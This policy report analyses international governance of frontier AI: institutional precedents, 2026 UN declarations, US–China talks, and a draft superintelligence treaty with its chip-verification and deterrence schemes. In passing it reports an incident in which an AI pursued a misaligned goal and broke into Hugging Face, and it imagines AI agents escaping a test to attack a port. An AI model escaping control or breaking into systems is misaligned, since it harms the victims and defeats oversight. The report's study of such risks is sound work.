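| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
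| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research together | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory |

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the world's chemical-weapons inspectorate, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. But a precedent is useful only if the conditions that made it work also hold for AI.

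### The climate panel and the UN's AI panel

The IPCC had a mature science to summarise. Ho and colleagues note that one recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. There is much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and companies hold much of the best evidence, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard to disown later, but its last full cycle took nearly eight years, which would be far too slow for AI.

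The UN General Assembly created a faster body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). They write annual reports and shorter briefs that inform governments without prescribing policy, and the findings do not need UN approval. The panel could therefore publish a brief on the Hugging Face break-in two months after OpenAI acknowledged responsibility.

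The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the panel's conclusions. Ho and colleagues expected this trade-off and suggested that rapid change might require nimbler panels with less political authority. The panel's mandate also excludes military AI, although a model that can break into networks is useful to armies as well as criminals.

### Aircraft, banks and uranium

ICAO sets aviation standards and audits how well governments enforce them, but it cannot ban an airline. Its standards have force because each country decides which airlines may land there. When American officials downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the rating recovered in 2023. Airlines and governments also want to prevent crashes, which are visible and frighten customers.

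AI fits this approach only partly. A government can stop a foreign company from selling a model to its citizens, but it cannot easily stop them from downloading a free one. A laboratory that uses a model only for its own research sells nothing that other countries could refuse.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has considerable power without a treaty. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, which makes banks warier of them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Large countries are harder to pressure. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not add Russia to its lists, despite Ukraine's requests.

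An article on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that states created the IAEA when nuclear technology exposed the limits of national regulation, and that AI now needs an institution of its own. The IAEA's inspection work is easier because bombs require rare materials that inspectors can measure. Countries that accept inspections get help with civil nuclear power in return. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and neither had to open its own weapons programme to the agency.

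Advanced chips, like fissile material, are scarce, which makes some form of inspection conceivable, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. The IAEA model fits the politics of AI even less well, because the most capable systems are in the United States and China. An AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the kind of powerful state whose weapons the IAEA did not inspect.

### Vaccines, reactor fuel and particle physics

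Gavi helps poorer countries buy vaccines by negotiating bulk contracts. This works partly because vaccines are harmless if someone diverts them. The IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, and its fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb.

The benefits and dangers of a powerful AI model are harder to separate, because the skill that finds flaws in a hospital's software also helps an attacker. A Frontier AI Collaborative could keep its models on its own servers and offer cheap, monitored access, much as the fuel bank supplies fuel without the technology to enrich it. Ho and colleagues warn that access alone might achieve little in places without good internet connections, computing power or trained staff. They also suggest offering access as a reward for joining a safety regime, which would give countries outside the AI race a reason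 to take part.

Twelve European states founded CERN in the 1950s to share the cost of accelerators they could not easily afford alone. The research had little direct commercial or military value. Leading AI companies, by contrast, can already pay for their own computing, and their models are valuable trade secrets. Researchers in a joint AI Safety Project would need access to those models and might copy them. The project could also draw safety experts away from the companies that most need them.

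Ho and colleagues propose practical answers to both problems. Experts could work for a company and the project at the same time. Researchers who design tests may only need to send a model questions, while those who study its internal workings need its weights but can often use an older model. A joint project therefore looks feasible for much safety research, though not for examining the newest models before release.

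### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues turned the aviation model into a detailed plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). It has four parts:

1. A group of states founds an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards for national regulation of civilian AI.
2. The organisation examines each country's laws and enforcement and certifies the countries that pass. National regulators still deal with the companies.
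3. Members ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries or relied on it in their supply chains.
4. Members may also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs to AI.

The threat of exclusion works if a country would lose more from being excluded than it gains from lax rules. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and weak regulation saves each of them $3 billion. One is based in a small country and makes 60% of its sales to members, so exclusion would cost it $6 billion. Its government has a strong reason to seek certification. The other has a huge home market and makes only 20% of its sales to members. It would lose $2 billion, so its government might prefer to stay out.

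The plan therefore depends on a large membership. If neither the United States nor China joined, members would be banning most of the world's best models from their own hospitals and banks. An excluded government might also retaliate with tariffs or bring a case at the World Trade Organization.

Supply chains would be difficult to police, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped design a washing machine. Members could first apply the ban to chatbots and agents that companies sell directly, then extend it if they found a way to trace other uses.

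Certifying countries is attractive partly because the standards could require national law to cover models that companies never release. The European Union might not meet that requirement if courts read the AI Act's research exemption broadly.

### What exists in December 2026

Existing bodies do parts of what Ho and colleagues described, mostly the parts that require no enforcement.

| Body or agreement | Who takes part | What it can do |
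|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Assess evidence and publish it |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN member states, with companies and other groups | Discuss the panel's findings, but not make rules |
| Network of AI safety institutes | A small group of governments, including the United States but not China | Develop and compare tests, but not block a model |
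| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it, including some outside Europe | Impose binding duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| China's proposed cooperation organisation | Open to other countries | Coordinate standards and help poorer countries develop AI, if it works as planned |

The network, whose members OpenAI wants to use for its standards, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have jointly tested the same models in several languages. If two institutes get different results from the same model, they can find out whether their methods caused the difference before a government relies on either result.

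The Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty, but it contains little about losing control of AI. It exempts national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A laboratory whose AI was designing its own successor could therefore fall outside the convention.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. According to Völkerrechtsblog, China was the first major power to make a formal proposal of this kind. An organisation that started with development aid might attract many members, but its usefulness for safety would depend on whether it could inspect Chinese laboratories as well as foreign ones.

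### Three days at the United Nations

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI, and that all three had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

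In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel had presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglected corporate liability. They also called the panel opaque. Their criticism of the panel's emphasis is fair, since OpenAI chose to relax the safeguards and run the test. But the panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and a company can be liable for an accident whose technical cause still needs research.

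The same day, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration that AI must stay under human control. It asks companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

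Twenty-two leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission backed the declaration at its launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

At a UN assembly in 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump said that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that America was far ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there.

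On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. Amodei said that badly managed AI could threaten all of humanity, and that the problem was bigger than any one company. ABC News pointed out that Altman's and Amodei's companies had both released new models in the week since the two men called for slower development. Bengio, who also addressed the council, called the dangers "real and imminent" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

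The UN Security Council could require every country to regulate frontier AI without anyone negotiating a treaty. It set a precedent in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States and China can each veto a similar resolution on AI, and Trump had rejected global regulation the day before the Council's briefing.

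### Washington and Beijing

Although Trump rejected global rules, his administration still held talks with China on AI. After a US–China summit that month, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Bessent and He had discussed this arrangement just before the UN meetings.

An incident channel is a modest measure, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from a test in an American data centre and began shutting down computers at a Chinese port, Chinese officials might think the attack was deliberate. A prompt American message admitting the accident and describing how to recognise the agents would help them stop the damage and give them a reason not to retaliate.

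The other side would still have to answer the call and believe the message. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. The channel will be more useful if technical staff use it for minor incidents first, so that each side has some experience of whether the other is honest before a crisis.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

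Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise covered one decision, but "military decisions" could mean anything from launching a missile to ordering spare parts. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word.

### The Paris call and the planned G20 compact

Other governments continued in smaller groups. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a joint declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not include Google, Meta or xAI.

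The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to build a public repository that could hold test methods and results. That would let a country without its own institute see how a model had performed elsewhere. But how much they publish depends largely on who decides what is sensitive, as with embedded evaluators' public reports.

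Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate more closely on AI, including on security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain also plans to seek an AI compact through the G20 group of large economies in Manchester in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, the European Union and the African Union, so it brings together the main developers and many of their customers.

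The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. A British compact could also go ahead without the United States, but it would then lose the main advantage of using the G20. A narrow text on incident reports might have the best chance, because the United States and China have already begun to arrange such reports between themselves.

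### Using the law that already exists

Lawyers could also apply existing international law to AI without waiting for a new agreement. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from company leaders require urgent international legal efforts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and other experts formed the Oxford Process because official talks on cyberspace had stalled. They published statements, each with more than 100 signatories, on how existing law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections, and planned to turn to AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

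In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. This rule could apply to AI. Suppose a regulator learns on Monday that AI agents in a local data centre are breaking into foreign hospitals, but does nothing until Friday. The hospitals' government would have a plausible claim for the harm done after Monday. Its claim for earlier harm would be weaker, unless it could show that the regulator should have known.

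This rule could reward governments for not inspecting their laboratories. An expert statement could reduce that incentive by explaining what a careful state should check, such as whether developers isolate dangerous tests. Courts and foreign ministries could use the statement but would not have to follow it. The International Court of Justice also cannot normally judge a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

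*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law-review article, examines whether international law should govern AI at all. The case for doing so is strongest when harm crosses borders, because the victim's own government cannot regulate the developer. It is weaker for problems that national courts can handle, such as biased hiring software.

### Missing powers, rival forums and weak promises

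The absence of the United States and China is the most serious obstacle. Other countries, even acting together, cannot slow the leading laboratories directly. They can set conditions for selling to their citizens, though, and American companies signed the Paris call after their president had rejected global rules. Ho and colleagues observe that a small club of like-minded states can decide faster but may find it harder to enlist others later. The founders could leave some of the rules open until the two leading powers join, but the agreement would be weaker in the meantime.

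Rival forums can also create duplicate reporting. A developer might eventually report the same escape to its national regulator, the safety institutes, a UN body and a US–China channel, each with its own definition of a serious incident. Military AI is discussed in separate talks. According to The Science Diplomat, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether the rules would be binding. But with several forums, work can continue in one when another stalls. A common incident form would remove much of the duplication without merging the institutions.

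Poorer countries have a vote in the General Assembly but little influence over the companies. Kenya is the only African member of the network of safety institutes. Trade restrictions could make this inequality worse, since a country might lose certification only because it lacks trained inspectors. Ho and colleagues recommend financial and technical help. The standards could also set fewer requirements for a country with no frontier developer, which mainly needs rules on how people use AI and an office that can respond to incidents.

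Countries can easily sign a declaration and then ignore it. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the September calls but wanted every country to enforce licensing before development and release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Any country could start these measures without waiting for the UN, although a small country that excluded a leading developer might hurt its own economy more than the company.

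Some declarations lead to law. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe AI risks, and California made such frameworks compulsory the following year. The summit was not the only cause, but the law was easier to pass because leading companies had already accepted the practice. Governments could likewise write the Paris promise to publish test results into their own laws. A promise to stop research is much harder to turn into law one country at a time, because each country would fear that its rivals were continuing in secret.

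## A binding treaty on superintelligence and how it would be checked

A treaty could ease this fear by binding rival countries at the same time and letting each check the others. The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose fifteen articles, with commentary on each. They want the ban to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

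### Fifteen articles

| Articles | Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| I–II | Purpose and definitions | Do not build superintelligence or let anyone in the country build it |
| III | Institutions | Accept an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, with a technical body under it |
| IV | Training | Get approval above 10²² FLOP; carry out no training above 10²⁴, and no further training of finished models above 10²³ |
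| V–VI | Chips | Register clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, keep them in monitored sites and track new chips from the factory |
| VII | Chip use | Accept continuous checks, or switch the chips off |
| VIII–IX | Research | Ban or supervise research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train |
| X | Inspections | Admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours and protect whistleblowers |
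| XI–XII | Disputes and penalties | Answer a complaint within five days; violators face sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| XIII–XV | Review and withdrawal | Let the technical body test new models; give 12 months' notice before leaving |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and the draft measures other chips against it.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The draft also closes the loophole in Miotti's earlier treaty, which counted only 32-bit operations. Developers would have to count the 16-bit equivalent or the operations they actually performed, whichever was higher.

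Companies could keep running their existing models but could hardly improve them. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 38 times as much computation as the draft would allow for a new one. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, give supervised access to its data and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. A Brazilian hospital group that wanted to train a diagnostic model in this range would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, although the technical body could create a presumption of approval for medical uses.

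### What 16 chips can do

An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a second, enough to reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and faster 8-bit arithmetic, which reduces these times to about a week and two years.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university laboratory might own that many but a hobbyist rarely would. The laboratory could use them to train a nine-billion-parameter model on about 185 billion tokens in 18 days without asking anyone's permission. Models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The laboratory would have to run an illegal project for years to reach the prohibited level, and an employee might report it during that time.

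Better algorithms would erode this protection. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in about 4.2 years, and the same 16 chips could produce it in 18 days. At the sixfold rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same drop would take about 2.6 years. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold.

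The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but it could not keep doing so for long. At a threefold gain each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips and ways of training across scattered sites. It does not restrict research on specific applications, such as drug discovery.

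The controls on new algorithms are the most intrusive part of the draft and the hardest to enforce, because people can develop an algorithm without a factory. The commentary estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. A small group with an unusual idea and ordinary computers could still escape notice.

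### Inspections that either power could block

The Executive Council would decide by consensus. If China suspected that a building in Nevada contained 5,000 undeclared chips, it could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the United States could veto it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's executive council vote to stop it.

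*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an alternative version of the text with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and other countries would elect the remaining ten members. A majority could order an inspection, so the suspected country could not block it alone. But the two leading powers might refuse to join a treaty that let other countries send inspectors into their military sites.

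If the United States vetoed an inspection, China could still investigate through its own intelligence services, which both powers would keep using. China could also treat the veto as evidence of guilt, but the United States might instead be protecting unrelated military secrets in the building. A better rule for a two-member council would let an inspection go ahead unless both members object. The draft already lets the inspected country approve the individual inspectors, which gives it some protection against spies.

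### Finding the chips

Inspectors would begin with the largest sites. Under the draft's timetable, monitoring would cover clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines that supply them are visible in satellite images. But 16 H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

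To find smaller clusters, officials would compare owners' declarations with manufacturers' sales records, interview technicians and investigate the black market. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If only 1% of the lower estimate stayed hidden in one place, those 1,000 chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about a month.

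New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because only a few companies make the most advanced processors and the specialized memory they need. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a registered site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry would make this harder, since inspectors would need access to its factories too.

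A chip could also help prove its location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server in Frankfurt within four milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it. The chip signs its response with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the location.

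### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can count them, seal the equipment and install cameras. They still have to find out whether the chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

One method is *compute accounting*. The operator records every job, and inspectors re-run a sample on computers that both countries trust. They also check whether the unexplained time would be enough for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies about 88 million a year. A forbidden run would use less than 1% of that, so the inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the centre's time, including the hours when its owner said the chips were idle.

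A cruder method would restrict the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones. Inspectors would not need to see the operator's code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If one layer failed, another might still detect a violation. These methods are at very different stages of development.

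| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Usable now, if countries grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden chips and false records | Usable now, but results are uncertain |
| Location by signal delay | Whether a chip is near its declared site | Possible with existing technology, but keys need better protection |
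| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether they could train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the operator's records are true and complete | Needs development and testing |
| Security features in chips | Which programs ran | Perhaps two to five years from resisting a hostile state |

Each country may suspect the other of tampering with a network tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design meant to overcome this problem, but the design is still schematic.

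*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes checks that catch forbidden work as it happens from audits that expose false declarations afterwards. An audit might be enough to enforce a limit on ordinary models, but it would come too late if a forbidden training run had already produced a superintelligence.

If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch them off. *The Closing Window* (2026) also treats this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the chips have no power. Switching chips off is simple and needs no new technology, but customers would lose the services that ran on them. In the treaty's early years, governments might have to choose between weak checks and a large economic loss.

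The treaty is also vulnerable to distributed training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that separate clusters below the 16-chip limit could together carry out training that the treaty bans, and recommends a chip registry, whistleblower programmes and limits on unregistered memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training techniques keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

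The draft was written in 2025, when running existing models did not obviously speed up AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up that research considerably, so a treaty signed now would also have to monitor what existing models are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan prompts and answers for forbidden research, but notes that users or models could disguise it. Such scanning would also be far more intrusive than counting chips.

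### The race argument

Opponents of a treaty often argue that a country has to race. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive lead over the others.
2. A country that holds back hands that lead to its rival.
3. Nobody can reliably detect cheating, so a rival's promise is worthless.

The claim about a decisive lead depends on the builder being able to control what it has built. If it cannot, the winner may be destroyed along with everyone else, which is why Scher and colleagues call the race "lose-lose". If control turns out to be possible, the claim is much stronger, because a lead of a few months could grow quickly once AI did the research. Governments do not know whether control is possible, so a country that races is relying on its ability to solve the control problem quickly.

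The second premise is broadly true of a country that stops alone, though it may take a while to lose its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rivals, one six months ahead of the other. Gan assumes that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would have less and less to learn, and would need about a year to catch up. If both stopped, the gap would stay the same. The premise is therefore a good reason to reject one-sided restraint, but not to reject a treaty.

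Whether cheating would ruin a treaty depends on how much each side could gain by it. Gan gives each country a score for four possible outcomes, based on its chance of survival, its share of control over AI and its costs. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one races alone and 40% if both race. The table shows country A's scores, and country B's are the mirror image. The last column repeats the calculation with a 40% risk when one country races alone.

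| Country A | Country B | A's score if racing alone carries a 20% risk | A's score if it carries a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Pauses | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With a 20% risk, this is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever B does, A scores higher by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and score 1.0 each, although each would have scored 2.5 if both had paused. Trust alone cannot solve this, because A would gain by cheating even if it were certain that B would comply.

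With a 40% risk, the game becomes an *assurance game*. A's best outcome is now for both to pause, so it has no reason to cheat if B complies. But A would still race if it expected B to race, and on these figures it should pause only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to pause. The game changes at a risk of 34%. Evidence about the danger could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections would, if both governments believe it.

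Even in the prisoner's dilemma, imperfect detection can deter cheating. Suppose a country that cheats scores 1.0 if it is caught, because the other country resumes racing, and 3.2 if it is not. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating scores 2.5 on average, no better than complying. This answers the third premise for a government that calculates this way, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, because a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Gan's scores are illustrative, and a government that valued supremacy more highly would need a stronger deterrent.

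A gradual approach suits an assurance game because it lets each country observe the other before taking a larger risk. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels, announce large training runs in advance and test inspection methods before accepting binding limits. The incident channel they agreed to in 2026 would be a modest start.

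### How long a pause could hold

A pause may become less stable even if everyone complies. In Gan's example, computing power keeps doubling every six months while both countries hold their models at their current levels. If the follower began cheating on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it began after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so inspections would have to become more intensive and expensive.

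Eventually the inspections would cost more than a country gained from the agreement. In the example this happens after about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for a US–Chinese agreement, includes a five-year pause. The MIRI draft's ban could last decades.

Article VI offers a partial remedy by letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. That would slow the growth in computing power that makes the pause unstable. It would also leave fewer chips for hospitals, schools and everyone else who uses AI lawfully.

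### A joint AGI project

Countries could instead build advanced AI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers a tentative plan modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, hire one or more companies to do the work and eventually build superintelligence.

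The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founding countries. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six would have to agree to unlock it.

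If an American president tried to keep the finished system for the United States, the other founders could shut down the data centres and refuse to unlock the model. But a government that had prepared for this could disable the switches on its own territory and copy the model while it was in use. The safeguards would make a seizure harder and more visible, but would not rule it out.

A monopoly could let the project slow down at dangerous moments, since it would have no close competitor. It would first have to get well ahead, and Forethought proposes training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise take place. China could join later but would not be a founder. Chinese leaders would probably see the project as a Western attempt to win the race and respond by speeding up their own work. The plan therefore deals better with the risk of one country dominating than with the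 risk that nobody can control superintelligence, because the project would still set out to build it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect rival states to restrain each other without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would disable the project. It might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence.

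Sabotaging AI projects requires no treaty, and states have done similar things before. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges. However, Iran continued to enrich uranium, and both countries bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Sabotage can delay a program, but it may have to be repeated and may escalate.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a system would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's projects. The projects are hard to see without inspectors. Suppose one of 100 suspicious buildings contains a forbidden project, and intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of identifying it and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average they would flag about six buildings, about five of them wrongly. Inspectors could visit all six, but a state that relied on sabotage would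 have to attack harmless sites or risk missing the forbidden project.

Disruption may become harder too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow both sides, but that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence by sabotage is probably best understood as a fallback for governments if they have no treaty or if a treaty fails.

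### Concentrated power, permanent bans and force

The draft would give two governments great power over other countries' computing. They could veto any decision of the technical body, amend the agreement by themselves and perhaps disable other countries' chips remotely. Every member state would have to move large clusters into monitored sites, and officials would track researchers' careers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people.

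That reply supports having some agreement, but it does not show that these powers need so few checks. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any use of verification technology for enforcement. Governments could also publish the reasons for each ban on a line of research, without the dangerous details, and let researchers appeal to an independent court.

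A ban intended to be temporary could also become permanent. The agreement has no end date, and its articles do not specify what evidence would justify lifting the ban. The commentary suggests some conditions, including a long record of success in alignment research. But either council member could refuse to relax the rules, perhaps because it was behind and benefited from the delay. A fixed expiry date, however, would let either power restart the race by refusing to renew. It would be better to write the conditions into the treaty and have independent scientists report on them at the review conferences, which the draft already requires every three years.

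The right to withdraw would mean little in practice, because a departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment during the 12-month notice period. A government that left to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a bomb three years later and kept its weapons despite sanctions.

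Article XII therefore allows force as a last resort, including cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, even against countries that never joined. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger had passed. Only members would have agreed not to treat such an attack as aggression. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, but many lawyers would deny that training a model is one.

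The Executive Council would review each use of force afterwards. Since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The threat of force might deter a small country from building a secret data centre, but it would be least credible against the United States and China, where it is most needed. If one of them cheated, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the project continue.
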